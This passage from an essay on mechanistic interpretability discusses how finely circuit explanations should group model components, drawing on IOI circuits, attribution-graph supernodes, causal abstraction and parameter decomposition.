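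F(C), the circuit's average logit difference, does not reflect this gain. It is about 3.10 whether a researcher describes the circuit as 26 nodes, seven classes or three steps, because the same heads run in each case. A size penalty would be smaller if the classes were the nodes, but researchers choose the nodes before the search and find the classes after it.

Using the classes as nodes would also hide the circuit's known incompleteness. The completeness test would cover only the 2⁷ = 128 sets made of whole classes, instead of 67 million sets of heads. One of the sets that showed the circuit to be incomplete contains parts of three classes, so the coarser test could not include it. The classes also group heads that behave differently. Of the eight backup heads, four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects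 of clauses.

One experiment in the study tests a merger of values. The duplicate token and induction heads could send later heads the identity of the repeated name, or only the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position. The effect was less than 8 percent of the drop in logit difference from patching the S-inhibition heads. Altering the position signal instead caused at least 88 percent of that drop. For this task, a position is therefore a good approximation of what these heads output. These nodes all pass the minimality test despite the surplus detail inside them, and finding that detail improves none of the circuit's scores.

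The three-step algorithm also predicts that the model will have no name to output if both names occur twice, because the second step rules out both. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence repeated the other name. The model still chose correctly in most cases, so the algorithm describes it only roughly.

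### Supernodes

Researchers who work with learned features group them too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layers' outputs from features, only a few of which are active at once. They draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes include the active features at each token, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones. Pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

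They therefore group features by hand into supernodes. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, and all three promote the same later features. Grouping them therefore simplifies the graph without losing anything that matters, whereas pruning would remove features that contribute.

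Ameisen and colleagues check the groups by reversing the sign of every feature in a supernode and seeing which other features change. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakens the features for saying something that begins with "DA", as the graph implies. This shows that each group as a whole has the expected effect, but showing that its members are interchangeable would require swapping one for another.

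Their numerical scores measure pruning instead. The completeness score reflects how much of the nodes' input comes from features rather than from unexplained error. In the graph for another acronym, it is 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55. They do not try to quantify whether the supernodes are coherent, and leave readers to judge. They call the grouping ad hoc and laborious, and say that it probably loses information. They also tried clustering features automatically by outputs or connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

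*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports more success with a language model that reads descriptions of the features and sorts them into supernodes. Its groups score as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, it found a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. But a group can be easy to interpret even if the model being studied treats its members differently, so these measures do not establish whether merging them is correct.

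Supernodes are necessary partly because individual features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Larger transcoders also reproduce the model more accurately, so greater accuracy comes with more specific features, which then need more grouping.

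Merging can also hide part of a mechanism. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one prompt about capitals produces a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features in the first layer. The graph becomes much easier to read, but it no longer shows that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the model works that way, the simpler graph is inaccurate.

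### One direction or ninety heads

Grouping is hard to avoid in some circuits. Gao and Gao study how models learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. The model reads up to twelve sentences, each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar", then must label a new sentence. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class, such as complaint or compliment, at the label that follows it. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the labels that match.

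No single writer accounts for more than 5 percent of the effect. When Gao and Gao ablated six writers together, they did no more damage than when they ablated six random heads from the same layers. Individual readers also have small effects. Gao and Gao measure the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). In Qwen3-4B, knocking out twenty readers together lowers the margin by 0.74, but knocking out any one of them lowers it by at most 0.09. In Llama-3.2-3B, they tested 288 heads one at a time, and 271 changed the margin by no more than 0.03, but knocking out 24 heads that oppose the most recent label raised it by 1.90. A search that discarded every head with a small individual effect would lose most of this mechanism.

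No head in Qwen3-4B directly writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Gao and Gao therefore report populations of heads rather than a minimal, sparse circuit, and describe each population by the direction in the residual stream that its heads read or write. They did not run Wang and colleagues' more lenient minimality test, which ablates other heads first, and many of the heads might pass it.

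For each task, the writers all write along one direction, which Gao and Gao call u. With two classes, the position along u shows which class the sentence belongs to. Gao and Gao also tested whether anything else about the sentence matters by replacing it with another. A sentence from the other class changed the margin by −2.87 nats, while one of the same class and length changed it by only 0.08. In Woodward's terms, once the class is fixed, the rest of what the label token stores about the sentence is close to irrelevant to the answer.

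A direction is less detailed than a list of ninety heads by some measures and more detailed by others. It is one unit instead of ninety, and it distinguishes fewer states, since two values along u are enough for two classes, while the output of every head varies continuously. But the list is shorter to write down. Picking out ninety of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads takes about 450 bits, whereas specifying a direction takes a number for each of the residual stream's few thousand coordinates. The list is this short only because it leaves out what each head does, since that information is in the model.

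A description that mentions only the direction u also omits details that matter, because it would not predict how the effect changes when u is spread over several layers. On prompts where SmolLM3-3B does not store the class by itself, Gao and Gao added u to the label tokens. Adding it at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and spreading the same total over four layers raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the total, the gain from one layer fell to 0.20, while the gain from four layers rose to 0.69.

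The readers are also not copies of one another. Gao and Gao knocked out seventeen of the twenty readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. When they amplified the other three fourfold, the margin was still 0.46 nats below normal, and amplifying them eightfold made it worse. The seventeen heads must carry information that the three lack. The direction describes what the writers pass on, while the list of heads identifies the components that perform the computation, so replacing one with the other loses more than redundant detail.

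### When a merger is legitimate

Causal abstraction provides a test for mergers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare a low-level causal model L, such as a neural network, with a high-level model H, such as a short algorithm. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a second map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models agree exactly if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

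τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)),

where Solve gives the state that a model reaches under the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

In the version that fits circuits best, each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables and a function that converts the cluster's joint state into a value. Low-level variables outside every cluster are left out. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment breaks down into three operations. Marginalization drops variables, variable merge combines several variables into one, and value merge treats different values as the same. Coarsening consists of the two kinds of merge. Geiger and colleagues connect value merge with Yablo's pigeon argument.

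Marginalization resembles pruning but is more permissive. In one of their examples, a network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with three hidden units:

Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),  Y₃ = x₁ + x₂.

The output is half their sum. Replacing Y₃ with zero would ruin the output, but marginalizing it doesn't, because the high-level model then adds x₁ + x₂ to the output directly. A description can therefore omit a unit that the network needs, as long as it includes the unit's effect somewhere else.

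Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace a cluster's activations with those from another input, and make the matching change in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The four-valued X from earlier shows what this measure can detect. Suppose the network stores X as two nodes, A and B, and the cluster contains both. There are 16 ways to pair an original input with a replacement. Each row below groups the values of X differently and gives each group its best single output.

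| Values treated as the same | States distinguished | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 100% |
| 0 and 1; 2 and 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 75% |
| All four | 1 | 50% |

Merging 1 with 2 fails the measure because the network gives different outputs for them. The correct merger across A and B, which pruning could not find, passes. But four of the 15 possible groupings score 100 percent, including the one that merges nothing, and the measure has no size term to rank them.

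Any network is likewise a perfect abstraction of itself if τ and ω leave everything as it is. Geiger and colleagues prove more generally that translating a network's states one-to-one into other variables, which preserves every detail, is always exact. Causal abstraction therefore allows coarser variables but gives no reason to prefer them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) acknowledge in a footnote to *Evaluating Explanations* that without a simplicity requirement, the network itself could serve as the causal model, so a highly complex abstraction would have no point.

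### Charging for the size of the explanation

One remedy is to penalize the size of H instead of the size of the circuit. For the four-valued example, let the total penalty be the share of interchange tests that fail, plus λ for each bit needed to record the high-level variable's value. With λ = 0.3, the total is 0.6 for keeping all four values, 0.5 for merging everything, and 0.3 for the correct merger, which keeps only whether X is at least 2. The correct merger has the lowest total whether the network stores X as one node, as H and L, or as A and B. With the same λ, penalizing each node gave an empty circuit for A and B.

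In a larger network, however, marginalization can remove every intermediate variable, leaving a model that maps inputs straight to outputs. That model is exact and avoids any penalty for intermediate variables, but it omits the whole mechanism. Overly general causes pose a similar problem for accounts of proportionality. For the penalty to be useful, a researcher therefore has to require some intermediate steps, such as one variable for each class of heads. The researcher also has to decide how to weigh many variables with few values against a few variables with many values.

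Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as an explanatory virtue, a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three ways to measure it:

- **Parsimony** is the number of entities in the explanation.
- **Conciseness** is the length of the explanation in bits, given some background theory.
- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation.

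Circuit size is a measure of parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two problems with parsimony that also apply to circuits. It is often unclear what counts as an entity, and a very complex entity counts the same as a very simple one. Conciseness avoids the second problem but depends on the background theory, so a list of ninety heads can be shorter than a description of a single direction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one case in which changing the measure of simplicity helped. Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders partly by how few features are active at once, which is a measure of parsimony. Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length instead, which avoided unwanted splitting of features into narrower ones and gave them a principled way to choose the number of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

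The approach they find most promising, compact proofs, does not count components. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The explanation is more accurate if the bound is tighter, and simpler if the proof takes less computation. Checking every input gives a tight bound but takes a lot of computation, so an explanation is valuable if it lets the proof skip some of that work. So far, nobody knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

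### Training units to be simple

Another remedy is to make simplicity part of the search for units. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, note that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of component vectors. A component can span several neurons, heads or layers. Training gives the components three properties:

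- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

"Faithfulness" here concerns the weights, which is stricter than matching the model's behaviour. Minimality and simplicity are separate because neither is enough by itself. A single component equal to the whole network would be faithful, and would use only one component on every input. The simplicity loss blocks this solution by penalizing an approximation to

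Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_{c,l}),

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on input x and 0 otherwise, and P_{c,l} is the part of component c in weight matrix l. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to. A component therefore costs more if it uses more directions or more layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes a later version of the method, defines simplicity in the same way.

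Unlike a count of nodes, this objective penalizes detail inside each component. But rank measures how many directions a component uses, not how many values it distinguishes along them. If a network stored the four-valued X as a number along one direction, a component that read it would have rank one whether the task needed four values or two. The simplicity loss could remove a direction the task didn't need, but it could not merge X's values 0 and 1.

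Braun and colleagues tested the method only on toy models, where it recovered the known mechanisms up to a small error. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, the simplest nonzero pieces possible by this measure. They also require the output to stay intact when an adversary chooses which unneeded subcomponents to ablate, much like the strict faithfulness test discussed in the replication of the weight-sparse experiments.

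In attention layers, a subcomponent typically spans several heads, which suggests that a list of heads divides some computations in the wrong places. Bushnaq and colleagues introduce a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, based on description length, but they rarely used it because the subcomponents were usually interpretable without it. They argue that interpretability calls for the shortest description, but ask what kind of description that should be.

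### Does the right grain depend on the use?

A critic could reply that no measure of simplicity can settle how much detail to include, because that depends on what the explanation is for. A few coarse variables may be enough to explain a behaviour, but changing it may require individual neurons or weights. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, for example, that explanations which replace a network's layers with simpler functions make it difficult to edit its weights precisely. They used their own subcomponents to rewrite by hand part of how a model predicts emotions, and they could not have worked out which weights to change from a short account of the algorithm.

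Ameisen and colleagues reach a similar view when considering explanation. They group features differently depending on the claim they want to illustrate, and expect researchers to need features at several levels of abstraction at once. The three "digital" features can form one unit when the model has to produce an acronym, but the differences between them could matter if it had to reproduce the word's capitalization.

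However, changing a model's behaviour does not always require fine detail. Gao and Gao's models never learn to associate some properties, such as the third letter of a word, with labels, however many examples they see. When Gao and Gao wrote the class direction into the label tokens by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71 percent. This required knowing where in the network to write, but not altering any individual neuron.

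The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that there is a single correct grain, but it doesn't make the choice of grain arbitrary. Once a researcher has specified which outputs and interventions matter, there is a definite answer to whether two values can be merged, and interchange interventions can test it. A node count can't reflect what the explanation is for, because a circuit has the same number of nodes regardless.

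Researchers can also describe a network at more than one level of detail. Geiger and colleagues note that if one model is an exact abstraction of a network, and a second is an exact abstraction of the first, then the second is also an exact abstraction of the network. A researcher who wants to stop GPT-2 small from copying names needs to know about the eight backup heads, while someone who asks why it chose "Mary" may need only the three steps.
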